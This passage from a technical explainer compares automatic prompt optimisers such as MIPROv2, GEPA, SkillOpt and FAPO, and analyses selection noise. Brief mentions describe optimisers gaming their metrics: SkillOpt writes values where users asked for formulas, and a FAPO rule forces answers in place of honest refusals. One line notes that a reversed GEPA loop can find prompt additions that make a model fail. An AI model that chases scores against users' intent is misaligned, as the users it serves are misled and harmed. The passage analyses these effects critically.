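| D | 0 | 3 | (1/8) ÷ (4/12) = 0.38 |
| E | 0 | 1 | (1/8) ÷ (2/12) = 0.75 |

The next trial will probably use B. E still has a better chance than D, because it has failed only once.

The real calculation treats the options jointly. The blog post *dspy optuna prompt optimization* (2026) identifies the line of code that turns this on and explains that the choice of instruction affects which demonstrations work best. But the answer module alone has 25 pairings of an instruction with a demonstration set, so 40 trials test each pairing fewer than two times on average. I expect the search to be much better at finding instructions and demonstration sets that are individually good than at finding ones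 that work especially well together.

The scores are also noisy. If a combination is right 60% of the time, its score on 35 random tasks is typically off by about 8 points, so one trial can't distinguish it from a combination that is right 65% of the time. On 200 tasks the typical error falls to about 3.5 points, which is why the full evaluations matter.

More trials can't fix a poor set of candidates, because MIPROv2 writes all its instructions before the search begins and doesn't use the scores to revise them. If the answers have to follow a rule that appears in none of the instructions or demonstrations, all 625 combinations will lack it.

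The original experiments were much larger. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran about 300 trials on one two-module program, with 30 candidates for each of the four choices, or 810,000 possible combinations.

### The results from 2024

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues published their results in June 2024. The target model was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the instructions. These are average test scores over five runs:

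| Task | No optimisation | Instructions only (MIPRO) | Demonstrations only (random search) | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with negation | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Wikipedia questions | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| Finding evidence for claims | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Wikipedia questions with format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Flower classification | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
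| Flower classification, typo in seed prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Demonstrations alone beat MIPRO's instructions alone on every task except the one with format rules. That task required the model to write people's names in lower case, end every date with "Peace!" and put most other answers in capitals. A handful of examples can't easily convey rules like these, and the seed prompt already stated them.

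Much of the very large gain on the heart disease task could simply come from the model learning how to present its answer. The task has only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right. A starting score of 26.8 suggests that many of the model's answers were unusable, perhaps because they were in the wrong form. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues argue that good demonstrations mostly teach reasoning, since some sets worked much better than others. That may be true on the harder tasks.

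In a separate comparison using a version of OPRO, giving the proposing model more background raised the score for finding evidence from 25.7 to 32.5 but lowered the score on the logic puzzles from 76.1 to 73.5.

### Choosing examples against rewriting instructions

In the same month, Wan and colleagues, at Google, compared the two approaches more systematically. They combined five ways of getting an instruction, including no optimisation, with six ways of choosing demonstrations, including none. All the demonstrations came from the target model's own correct answers. The optimisers used 20% of the tasks, and the rest were for testing. These are some of the averages for PaLM 2:

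| | No demonstrations | Three at random | Three optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 60.3 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| Best instruction optimiser | 68.1 | 70.8 | 77.3 |

The best instruction optimiser was the 2023 method by Pryzant and colleagues, which uses written criticism as well as scores. Three random demonstrations with an unoptimised instruction came within about a point of it, and three well-chosen ones beat it by almost five points with the same number of evaluations. A simple search chose these demonstrations by repeatedly swapping one in the best set so far for another and keeping the change if the score improved.

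Optimising both instructions and demonstrations worked best, scoring 77.3, but it took twice as many evaluations as optimising either alone. Wan and colleagues got close to that score without extra evaluations by using a quarter of the normal number on instructions and the rest on demonstrations.

The demonstrations seem to have worked by giving the model a procedure to copy. In one task, the model has to work out who ends up with which partner after a series of swaps at a dance. The best demonstrations listed the pairs after each swap, and accuracy rose from 38% to 86%. Optimised instructions often described the same steps but helped less. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't help with spotting sarcasm, and the best demonstrations for that task gave only the answer. The model did the same, even though it had been instructed to proceed in stages.

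Some instruction optimisers also added worked examples to their prompts, although they were not designed to. In one case, the optimised instruction for a task on adjective order included several examples from the training data. The full text scored 84.5%, the examples alone 80.5%, and the instruction without them 71.0%.

These results are strong evidence about the models and tasks of 2024. The tasks had short answers that software could check, and Wan and colleagues note that they didn't test long-form writing or safety. The advantage of demonstrations was already smaller on a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, where demonstrations alone added 8.2 points and instructions 5.3. In 2025 Agrawal and colleagues found the opposite on some tasks, where GEPA's instructions beat MIPROv2's combination of instructions and demonstrations.

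### When to use these methods, and what they cost

Manning's *Optimizing prompt instructions*, a chapter in a book on DSPy, reports that people now generally consider GEPA and another recent method, SIMBA, the strongest optimisers in the framework. Searching by score still makes sense in some cases, such as when a metric takes few resources to run but returns only a number, like a click rate or an exact match, and no useful written feedback. LangWatch, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, recommends MIPROv2 for this case. It recommends plain bootstrapping when the instructions are right but the answers have the wrong form. Three correctly formatted replies are often easier to write than a complete description of the format.

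The choice of optimiser also depends on the amount of data. DSPy's optimiser guide suggests basic bootstrapping with about 10 examples, random search with 50 or more, and MIPROv2 with at least 200 and a budget of 40 or more trials. Elsewhere, DSPy recommends using only 20% of the examples for training and 80% for selection, the reverse of the usual split in machine learning. This suits these methods because a few successful runs supply enough demonstrations, while choosing among candidates with noisy scores takes many examples.

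Searching by score won't work if the prompts perform almost equally well. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, measured this by writing 16 system prompts and collecting 128 responses per task for each one. On tasks with precise formatting constraints, the choice of prompt made a clear difference. On competition maths problems, scores varied more between responses to the same prompt than between prompts, and neither their own optimiser nor GEPA improved the results when trained on all 30 problems. Adding problems made the prompts harder to tell apart, because different problems favoured different prompts and the average scores converged. Training on just two problems, chosen because the prompts' scores on them varied most, produced a better prompt. A designer can run a small-scale version of this check by trying a few very different prompts several times each. If the scores vary as much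 between repeats as between prompts, a search will mostly find prompts that scored well by chance.

According to DSPy, a typical optimisation run costs about $2 and takes about ten minutes, though the cost can range from a few cents to tens of dollars. A run can cost far more or take far longer if its metric needs a strong model judge or a slow tool, since even the small search above calls the metric 3,000 times.

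Long prompts can cost more than the search, because the company pays for them on every request. If each of two modules has four 300-token examples, the demonstrations add 2,400 tokens per request, or 2.4 billion over a million requests. At $0.20 per million tokens, that costs $480, though some providers charge less for repeated text. More demonstrations don't always raise the score. With Gemini 1.5 Flash and the unoptimised instruction, three demonstrations chosen by random search scored 83.3%, while all the available ones together scored 80.4%.

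Demonstrations also contain whatever was in the training tasks. If the refund assistant's optimiser bootstraps demonstrations from real requests, customers' messages and order details can end up in a prompt that the company sends with every later request.

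## Optimisers that rewrite instructions from recorded failures

A score-based optimiser uses a failed rollout only to lower a candidate's average score. If the refund assistant promises money back 45 days after delivery, MIPROv2 records a zero and does not use any explanation that came with the score. Since 2023, researchers have also built optimisers in which a language model reads records of failures and rewrites the instruction to prevent them. These optimisers can add a rule that was in none of the original candidates, as long as the failures or the feedback reveal it.

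### Written criticism in place of gradients

Pryzant and colleagues named their 2023 method ProTeGi, for Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients. One model call takes the current prompt and a few inputs that the target model got wrong, and describes flaws in the prompt that could have caused the errors. Another call edits the prompt to fix one of those flaws, and a third rewords the result to produce more variants. In each round, a beam search scores a sample of the new prompts and keeps the best four as the starting point for the next round.

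On four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and attempts to make a chatbot break its own rules, ProTeGi beat the starting prompt by 15.3% on average and an APE-style search by 3.9%. Each task had only 150 test examples. Each reported score is the best that any prompt in the final group achieved on the test set, which gives ProTeGi an advantage over a single starting prompt.

The word "gradient" is only an analogy here. A real gradient is calculated, and a small enough adjustment based on it reduces the error on the data used, whereas a written criticism is a model's guess about why the prompt failed. The guess can be wrong, and an edit that fixes one error can create others, so the optimiser still has to score every new prompt.

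*TextGrad*, which openly calls its gradients a metaphor, extends the method to chains of model calls. Take the simplest chain, in which a prompt produces an output and a second call evaluates it:

$$\text{prompt} \rightarrow \text{output} \rightarrow \text{evaluation}$$

TextGrad works backwards from the output to the prompt. A model reads the output and its evaluation and explains how the output should improve. It then reads the prompt, the output and that criticism, and explains how the prompt should change. A final call rewrites the prompt. A longer program needs at most one extra call for each link between its steps. In one example, revising the prompt raised accuracy on an item-counting task from 77.8% to 91.9%. The original prompt was to think step by step, and the revised prompt was to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and check the total.

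### One round of GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, also has a model rewrite prompts after reading failures, but it keeps a pool of candidates and tests each rewrite twice. It begins by scoring the seed prompt on the whole selection set. Each round then has six steps:

1. Choose a parent from the pool, using a weighted lottery.
2. Choose one module of the program. GEPA takes the modules in turn.
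3. Run the parent on a small batch of training tasks, three in the published experiments. Record the module's inputs, reasoning and outputs, along with the scores and feedback text.
4. Give the reflection model the module's current instruction and these records, and ask for a new instruction.
5. Run the program with the new instruction on the same three tasks. If the average score hasn't risen, discard the rewrite.
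6. If it has risen, add the new candidate to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

Step 4 uses the same request for every task. The reflection model is to identify the task and the input format, record task-specific facts, and include any general strategy that worked. It starts from the parent's text, so lessons can build up over several generations.

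GEPA chooses a module to rewrite without first working out which one caused the failure. If the search query was at fault but the summary prompt is next to be rewritten, the reflection model may add rules to a prompt that was already working. Step 5 is supposed to catch this.

Testing each rewrite before scoring it on the full selection set is also meant to save rollouts. A rejected rewrite uses six. On the Wikipedia questions, where the selection set has 300 tasks, a rewrite that passes uses 306. The run with Qwen3 8B used 6,871 rollouts in total, so after scoring the seed it could fully score at most 21 new candidates.

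Three tasks make a weak test, though. If a rewrite changes nothing and each task has an even chance of success on each run, the two versions will tie about 31% of the time and the rewrite will appear better about 34% of the time. In *AdaGEPA*, Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) checked 458 rewrites that had passed the small test during runs of GEPA and several variants. On the full selection set, 233 beat their parent, 54 tied and 171 did worse. Of the 150 rewrites from standard GEPA, 85 beat their parent. Gains on the three tasks were almost unrelated to gains on the full set, with a correlation of 0.08.

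The check didn't cover rewrites that failed the small test. Those rewrites may have been much worse, in which case step 5 still helps. But a candidate that passes by luck joins the pool, uses a full evaluation and can become a parent.

### How GEPA chooses a parent

The lottery depends on the candidates' scores on each task in the selection set, not on their averages. Suppose the set has four tasks and the pool has three candidates:

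| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Candidate B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Candidate C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

GEPA first finds the best score on each task and notes which candidates reached it. Candidates A and C tie for the best score on task 1, A leads on task 2, and B leads on task 3. All three tie on task 4 with a score of zero.

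It then removes any candidate that another dominates, meaning the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A dominates C because it does better on task 2 and equally well on the rest. A doesn't dominate B, because B solves task 3 and A doesn't. The remaining candidates form what economists and engineers call a Pareto frontier.

Finally, each remaining candidate gets one lottery ticket for every task on which it leads or ties. A has three (tasks 1, 2 and 4) and B has two (tasks 3 and 4):

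$$P(A) = \frac{3}{3+2} = 60\%, \qquad P(B) = \frac{2}{3+2} = 40\%$$

A greedy strategy, which revises whichever candidate has the best average, would always pick A. B and C have the same average, but B's prompt may contain a useful rule that A's lacks, while C solves nothing that A doesn't. GEPA therefore uses some of its rollouts on B and none on C.

Task 4 affects the odds even though no candidate solves it. Without it, A's chance would be two in three. If the metric only passes or fails each output, any task that all candidates pass or all fail gives each of them the same number of tickets. Many such tasks in the selection set bring the lottery closer to an even draw, so whoever picks the tasks also influences how widely GEPA searches, probably without intending to. Luck also affects the odds, because B may have solved task 3 by chance.

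The lottery affects only which prompts GEPA revises. GEPA still makes its final choice by average score, so B's strength on task 3 affects the result only if one of B's descendants wins overall or if GEPA combines B with another candidate. For programs with several modules, an optional merge step can combine two candidates that share an ancestor but have improved different modules. For example, if one has a better search prompt and the other a better answer prompt, the merged program gets both.

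Agrawal and colleagues tested the lottery by replacing it with other rules and leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. These are the results for Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks:

| | Wikipedia questions | Format constraints | Finding evidence | Privacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Best four candidates (beam search) | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
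| Best candidate only (greedy) | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| Pareto lottery | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

The greedy version got about half of GEPA's gain, so reading failures helps even with a crude rule for choosing which prompt to revise. In the search that Agrawal and colleagues illustrate, the greedy version found one good revision early and used the rest of its budget without improving on it. GEPA, which chooses by lottery, scored higher on all four benchmarks. But *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original GEPA scores come from single runs, so another set of runs could give a noticeably different margin.

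### Results on six benchmarks

The main experiments added two sets of maths problems. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B:

| Benchmark | No optimisation | Reinforcement learning | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia questions) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 64.33 |
| IFBench (format constraints) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 28.23 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 51.67 |
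| PUPA (privacy) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 86.26 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math (mixed maths) | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 52.40 |

Reinforcement learning had about six times as many rollouts as GEPA. Agrawal and colleagues capped GEPA's rollouts on each benchmark at roughly the number MIPROv2 had used, so the comparison between those two is fair in that respect.

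GEPA's gains were uneven across the six benchmarks. HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA account for about 83% of the total gain, while the other three rose by between 1.7 and 4.7 points. The three benchmarks with the largest gains all use programs with several steps and room for better procedures. For HotpotQA and HoVer, the feedback listed the documents the program had failed to find. A wrong answer to a maths problem gives the reflection model much less useful information, because knowing the right answer doesn't explain how to reach it.

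Reinforcement learning beat GEPA only on AIME. That benchmark has 30 problems, and each system attempted each one five times. Out of 150 attempts each, the untrained model got 41 right, GEPA 48 and reinforcement learning 57. With so few problems, gaps of seven and nine are too small to rank the three. Still, it would be unsurprising if training improved mathematical skill more than rewritten instructions did.

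Merging produced the worst single result, scoring 28.23 on IFBench compared with 36.90 for the seed prompt. GEPA returns the candidate with the best selection score, and the seed is always in the pool, so the winner must have at least matched the seed on the selection set. The loss appeared only on the test set, which contains 58 kinds of constraint that are absent from the training and selection tasks. Most likely, the prompt contained rules that suited the old constraints but interfered with the new ones. The greedy version also scored below the seed on this benchmark.

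Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing of the merges, which they had set identically for both target models. With GPT-4.1 Mini, merging raised the average from 65.2 to 66.4. A designer can't know in advance whether merging will help, so it is risky unless the test tasks resemble the selection tasks.

The GPT-4.1 Mini experiments also tested TextGrad with the same metric, feedback and rollout budget. It averaged 59.1, close to MIPROv2's 58.7 and six points behind GEPA. Written feedback alone therefore doesn't explain GEPA's lead. Part of the difference probably comes from how each method chooses which candidate to revise, since this version of TextGrad always revised the best one. Another part probably comes from feedback for individual modules, which TextGrad couldn't use. The GEPA runs with this model cost $86 in total, or $14 per benchmark.

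Later replications have had more mixed results. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) found no gain on HotpotQA with either of two newer models.

### How fair the reinforcement learning comparison was

The reinforcement learning runs in the table didn't adjust all of the model's weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it. Apart from a scaling factor, the new matrix is

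$$W' = W + BA$$

The rank, 16 in these runs, is the narrow dimension of $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072, less than 1% of that. Training only $B$ and $A$ takes far less memory but limits how the model can change. Researchers often combine this method with reinforcement learning.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore also tried full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, on a simplified version of HoVer with two searches. GEPA led by a similar margin, which makes it less likely that low-rank updates explain the result on HoVer. The question remains open for the other five benchmarks, including AIME, where reinforcement learning was already ahead.

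### From selection score to test score

A prompt usually scores lower on the test set than on the selection set, partly because the optimiser chose it for its selection score. In 2024, Wan and colleagues found that optimised demonstrations kept more of their score on new tasks than optimised instructions did. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the comparison and found the reverse, with GEPA's instructions losing less than MIPROv2's prompts. They mainly credit newer models for this result, as they do for GEPA's higher scores.

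GEPA's prompts may also carry over more easily because they mostly state rules, whereas older optimised instructions often worked by including examples from the training data. Some of these rules even help a different model. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points. But rules can also fit their training tasks too closely, as the IFBench result suggests. With the score reversed, GEPA's loop can also be used to find harmless-looking additions that make a model fail.

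### Are GEPA's prompts short?

GEPA's prompts are compact compared with MIPROv2's. In the most extreme case, MIPROv2's prompts were 9.2 times as long because they included full demonstrations. The typical difference is less clear, because Agrawal and colleagues describe GEPA's prompts as around 33% shorter in one passage and as less than 33% of the size, or more than 67% shorter, in another.

GEPA writes longer instructions than people do. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), where one model reviews another's use of software tools, GEPA expanded the reviewer's hand-written prompt from 358 tokens to 1,599 by adding detailed error criteria, edge cases and checklists. The system's two main scores rose from 91.0% to 92.5% and from 87.6% to 90.4%. At $0.20 per million tokens, the extra text costs about $248 per million requests. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), which used GEPA on algebra and science questions,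 prompts grew during the search, often to about twice their original length.

Instructions tend to grow under this method because GEPA prompts the reflection model to record what it has learned, and the metric normally doesn't penalise length. A rule that has stopped being useful stays in the instruction unless the reflection model happens to drop it while rewriting. Someone then has to read the longer text before approving it.

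### SkillOpt and limited edits

GEPA lets the reflection model rewrite an entire instruction at once, which can delete a good rule by accident. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, proposed limiting how much can change in one step. Their optimiser works on a skill, a text file of procedures that the software adds to an agent's context before each task. (An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, often using tools.) The standard procedure is as follows:

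1. Run the target model on 40 training tasks with the current skill file.
2. Have an optimiser model read the failures and the successes separately, in groups of eight, and propose edits. Each edit adds, deletes or replaces a piece of text.
3. Merge duplicate and conflicting proposals, giving priority to those that fix failures, and rank the rest.
4. Apply only the top few edits. The limit starts at four and falls to two.
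5. Score the new file on the selection set and keep it only if it beats the current one. A tie counts as a failure.

SkillOpt keeps a record of rejected edits and how much each one lowered the score, so that the optimiser model can avoid proposing them again. After every full pass through the training tasks except the first, it runs 20 tasks with both the old and the new file to see what has improved and what has got worse. The optimiser model then writes longer-term advice into a part of the file that ordinary edits can't change. It also keeps notes on which kinds of edit tend to work, which are never shown to the target model.

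With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt accepted only one to four edits on each of six benchmarks, and the final files were 379 to 1,995 tokens long. A reviewer could read one in a few minutes and could also inspect the record of every edit. The search used far more tokens, between 21 million and 214 million per benchmark.

Yang, Gong and colleagues compared SkillOpt with GEPA, TextGrad, hand-written skills and other methods in 52 combinations of model, benchmark and software setup. SkillOpt came first or tied for first in all 52. With GPT-5.5 answering directly, it averaged 82.3 over the six benchmarks, compared with 73.4 for GEPA and 58.8 with no skill file.

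That record is less decisive than it looks. The methods shared target models, test tasks and scoring, but the paper mentions no matched search budget. Many of the leads are also small, such as 83.1 to 82.7 and 89.6 to 89.5 over GEPA with GPT-5.2. And there are signs that the headline numbers are somewhat high. The paper reports how different settings affected GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks:

| | Web-search questions | Spreadsheets | Advanced maths |
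|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 84.8 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| SkillOpt, default settings | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| SkillOpt, no limit on edits | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |
| SkillOpt, no memory of rejected edits | 85.5 | 72.9 | 58.9 |
| SkillOpt, no long-term advice or private notes | 86.3 | 55.0 | 59.7 |
| SkillOpt, headline result | 87.3 | 80.7 | 66.9 |

On all three, the headline result matches the highest test score among the optimiser settings tried on the standard data split. If the researchers chose the settings by test score, the test set was no longer unseen. With its default settings, SkillOpt still beats GEPA, so such a choice would affect the size of its lead more than the order of the two.

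The evidence for limiting edits is also modest. Removing the limit lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points. But the maths score for a limit of four is 61.3 in one comparison and 56.5 in another, apparently with the same settings, so a four-point difference in maths could be chance. The exact limit made little consistent difference, and allowing 16 edits at a time worked about as well as allowing one or two. The protected advice and private notes had the clearest effect. Removing both lowered the spreadsheet score by 22.5 points.

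With GPT-5.5, almost half of SkillOpt's average lead over GEPA comes from the maths benchmark, which is a multiple-choice test. A representative rule in the finished file is to "prefer a justified stronger-result option" over true but weaker statements. This helps with choosing between answers, but probably not with proving theorems. SkillOpt also learned to fill spreadsheet cells with calculated values even when the request mentioned a formula. Nobody wrote that rule. The optimiser found it because the scoring code reads the values, so following the rule raised the score. However, some users who ask for a formula want one that updates when their data changes.

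*AtomSearch*, a newer method (Tong, Deng and colleagues, 2026), makes even smaller edits. It links each edit to particular failed and successful runs, and keeps some intermediate versions even if they bring no immediate gain. With one target model, AtomSearch beat SkillOpt on three of four tasks, including by 9.68 points on the same maths benchmark, and SkillOpt's files were 2.3 to 19.7 times as long as AtomSearch's.

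### AdaGEPA: choosing which failures to read

With three tasks per batch, a GEPA rewrite depends heavily on which three the reflection model is given. GEPA shuffles the training tasks and takes the next three, regardless of the parent's weaknesses. AdaGEPA can replace the third task with one more relevant to those weaknesses. For example, if a booking assistant's past scores show that it often gets restaurant reservations wrong, AdaGEPA may swap in a restaurant request. The other two tasks stay, and the later steps are the same as in GEPA. The swap needs no extra model calls, but for each kind of task, someone has to write rules that connect weaknesses to suitable examples.

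Chen and colleagues first tried replacing all three tasks, which helped early in the search but not reliably at the end. Fixing the parent's worst errors can damage what it already did well, and the two ordinary tasks may guard against that. Replacing the third task at random didn't help either, so the choice of replacement has to be informed.

Here are the average differences in selection score between AdaGEPA and GEPA, partway through the search and at the end, with the same number of rollouts for both:

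| Task | Pairs of runs | Partway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking requests in a dialogue (SGD), first study | 5 | +3.98 | +2.46 |
| SGD, second study | 5 | +1.79 | −0.40 |
| SGD, third study | 10 | +1.58 | −0.03 |
| Tracking requests in a dialogue (MultiWOZ) | 5 | +2.75 | +1.79 |
| HoVer | 5 | +3.87 | +2.47 |
| IFBench | 5 | 0.00 | +2.96 |
| PUPA | 5 | +0.09 | +1.26 |
| Writing code (TACO) | 5 | +0.64 | +0.72 |

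Chen and colleagues report a higher final score for AdaGEPA on all six benchmarks, but on SGD the final advantage appeared only in the first study and not in the two repeats. The early advantage appeared in all three SGD studies, so AdaGEPA seems to find good prompts sooner on this task but not to end with better ones. On new examples, the final prompts for MultiWOZ and HoVer kept leads of 3.1 and 1.9 points.

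These gains are useful to a team that can run only a short search, but they may not justify the work of writing the selection rules if the team can let GEPA run longer. The other five benchmarks have not had repeat studies like those that changed the findings on SGD.

### FAPO: changing the program as well

Changing the prompt can't fix every failure. For example, if a claim needs evidence from five articles but the program searches only three times, better search instructions will have a limited effect. FAPO (Fully Automated Prompt Optimization) gives the whole optimisation to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can change both the prompts and the program.

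The agent runs the program, sorts the failures by probable cause and proposes one change at a time. It must try editing prompts first, and may change settings or add steps only if those edits have stopped helping, the failures seem to come from the program's structure and the designer has allowed such changes. A separate reviewing agent checks each proposal for leaked data, changes to the scoring and anything else outside the permitted scope.

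Kassianik and colleagues compared FAPO with GEPA on the same six benchmarks with three target models, running each combination three times. They gave GEPA a strong reflection model, Claude Opus 4.6. FAPO won 15 of the 18 comparisons, by 14.1 points on average, and lost all three on AIME by small margins. Most of the average comes from cases where only FAPO could change the program:

| | Comparisons | FAPO wins | Average lead over GEPA |
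|---|---|---|---|
| FAPO changed the program (HoVer and IFBench) | 6 | 6 | 33.8 |
| FAPO changed only prompts (other four benchmarks) | 12 | 9 | 4.3 |

On HoVer, FAPO added a fourth and sometimes a fifth search. On IFBench, it added code that corrects the format of the model's answers. Both changes are sensible, but they are evidence about the value of changing a program, not about which system writes better prompts. The lead of 4.3 points is a fairer comparison of the prompts, though the two systems searched in different ways and had no common limit on rollouts.

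FAPO's results also varied more. With a small Google model on IFBench, it averaged 62.3 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28.8. Kassianik and colleagues attribute this mainly to whether a run discovered a change to the program, so a company that runs FAPO only once could get a high or a low score.

Its work on HotpotQA shows how diagnosed failures become rules. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the failures included 13 answers that were nearly right but too wordy, 8 refusals to answer and 17 wrong answers. A rule to keep answers brief raised the selection score from 39.2 to 65.7, and a rule to always give an answer raised it to 70.3. Exact match scores both an honest "I don't know" and a wrong guess as zero, so the second rule could only help on this metric. In a medical or legal product, the same rule could do harm while still raising the score.

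The designer can limit the optimiser to editing prompts, as Kassianik and colleagues did for a task on classifying security flaws. Those edits raised GPT-5's accuracy from 72.1% to 76.1%. If the designer also lets the optimiser change the program's steps and branches, whoever approves the result has to review code as well as prompts.

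## Testing whether the gain is real

An optimiser returns the candidate with the highest selection score, and that score usually overstates how good the prompt is. A prompt can score well because it is better or because the selection tasks happened to suit it, so picking the highest of several scores tends to pick a lucky one. The apparent gain from this luck is selection noise. It can make a worthless rewrite look like an improvement, so rising scores in an optimiser's log are poor evidence that the system got better.

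### How much luck to expect

Suppose the refund assistant's optimiser writes several new prompts, all exactly as good as the seed. On any particular selection set, some will score slightly above the seed and some slightly below. The optimiser keeps the highest, so it will usually report a gain. If it tries $k$ of these candidates on $n$ tasks, the expected size of that gain is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

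Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between a candidate's score and the seed's score on the same task. Dividing it by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the typical error in one comparison, so halving that error takes four times as many tasks. The other factor accounts for trying many candidates and grows slowly, from 2.1 for nine candidates to 3.0 for ninety.

Giummarra and colleagues worked this out for a GEPA run on HotpotQA, the Wikipedia questions. GEPA had scored nine candidates on 100 selection tasks, and $\sigma$ was 0.181:

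$$\frac{0.181}{\sqrt{100}} \times \sqrt{2\ln 9} = 0.0181 \times 2.10 = 0.038$$

That is 3.8 points out of 100. GEPA's winning prompt had scored only 1.3 points above the seed, on a measure that combines accuracy, correct format and successful completion. On 500 test questions, it scored 0.8 points below the seed.

The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, that the candidates are independent, that none is truly better or worse than the seed, and that there are many of them. With few candidates, it overestimates the expected gain. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the second factor should be 1.03 for four candidates, not 1.67. For nine, it should be about 1.49, which lowers the expected gain from 3.8 points to 2.7. Giummarra and colleagues also ran a simulation that randomly flips the signs of the real score differences and keeps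 the best of nine, which gave a median of 2.6.

The candidates' measured gains may also not be independent, because the optimiser compares every candidate with the same seed score. If the seed prompt scored low by chance, all the candidates look better than they are. In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half the variance in a measured gain was common to all the candidates in a round. Real rewrites are also often worse than the prompt they replace, so the best of nine may show a smaller gain than the best of nine harmless rewrites would.

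These are the figures for all four optimisation runs with one of the study's two target models, DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Run | Selection tasks | Candidates | Luck, by formula | Luck, simulated median | Luck, simulated 95th percentile | Gain on selection set | Gain on test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 9.1 | +0.8 | −6.2 |
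| SkillOpt, maths | 50 | 20 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, maths | 100 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +6.0 | +4.4 |

Only the last run gained more than luck would plausibly produce, and only its gain clearly held up on the test set. Four runs are too few to establish a rule, and Giummarra and colleagues recommend the formula as a warning sign, not as a threshold for accepting a prompt.

### Selection scores against real gains

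Hu and Tang measured the error directly. They ran GEPA and MIPROv2 on three tasks, then scored each optimiser's returned prompts on 600 tasks that optimiser had never used. A larger Qwen model wrote the prompts for a small one with 4 billion parameters, and Hu and Tang ran each setting five times.

With only 16 selection tasks, GEPA's selection scores overstated the gains. They showed a gain of 38.8 points at sorting questions by type, but the real gain was 19.2. For sorting bank customers' messages, they showed a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. On school maths problems, where the model already got 95% right, they showed a gain of 6.2 points for a prompt that was 0.9 points worse than the seed prompt. With 256 selection tasks, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

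The larger selection set made GEPA's score more accurate but did not give it better prompts. With 2,250 rollouts, GEPA could build a pool of 91 candidates if it scored each on 16 tasks, but only 9 if it scored each on 256. The wider search apparently made up for choosing between candidates on noisier scores. MIPROv2, which picks from a list of instructions fixed in advance, did benefit from the larger set on the question-sorting task, with a real gain of 11.4 points instead of 5.8. A team with few rollouts can therefore reasonably give GEPA a small selection set, as long as it doesn't rely on the resulting score to measure the gain.

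Hu and Tang tested several rules that require stronger evidence before accepting a rewrite, using simpler loops in which a model rewrites its own instruction. One rule was a standard significance test, and another used half of the selection tasks to choose a rewrite and the other half to confirm it. Over whole runs, none of the rules beat keeping whichever instruction scored higher. Strict rules block some bad rewrites, but they also block good ones whose advantage is too small to prove on 16 tasks.

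Leaving the search unchanged and checking its result worked better. Scoring the seed prompt and the latest prompt on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains.

### Two newer models on two benchmarks

The study by Giummarra and colleagues is the most careful independent test of GEPA and SkillOpt so far. It tested prompts for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, open models that reason before they answer, each running on a single Apple computer. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the revisions. The benchmarks were HotpotQA and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. Each optimiser started from a one-line instruction, which also served as the baseline. Each benchmark supplied 150 training tasks and up to 100 selection tasks. There were 500 test tasks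 for HotpotQA and 250 for MATH-500.

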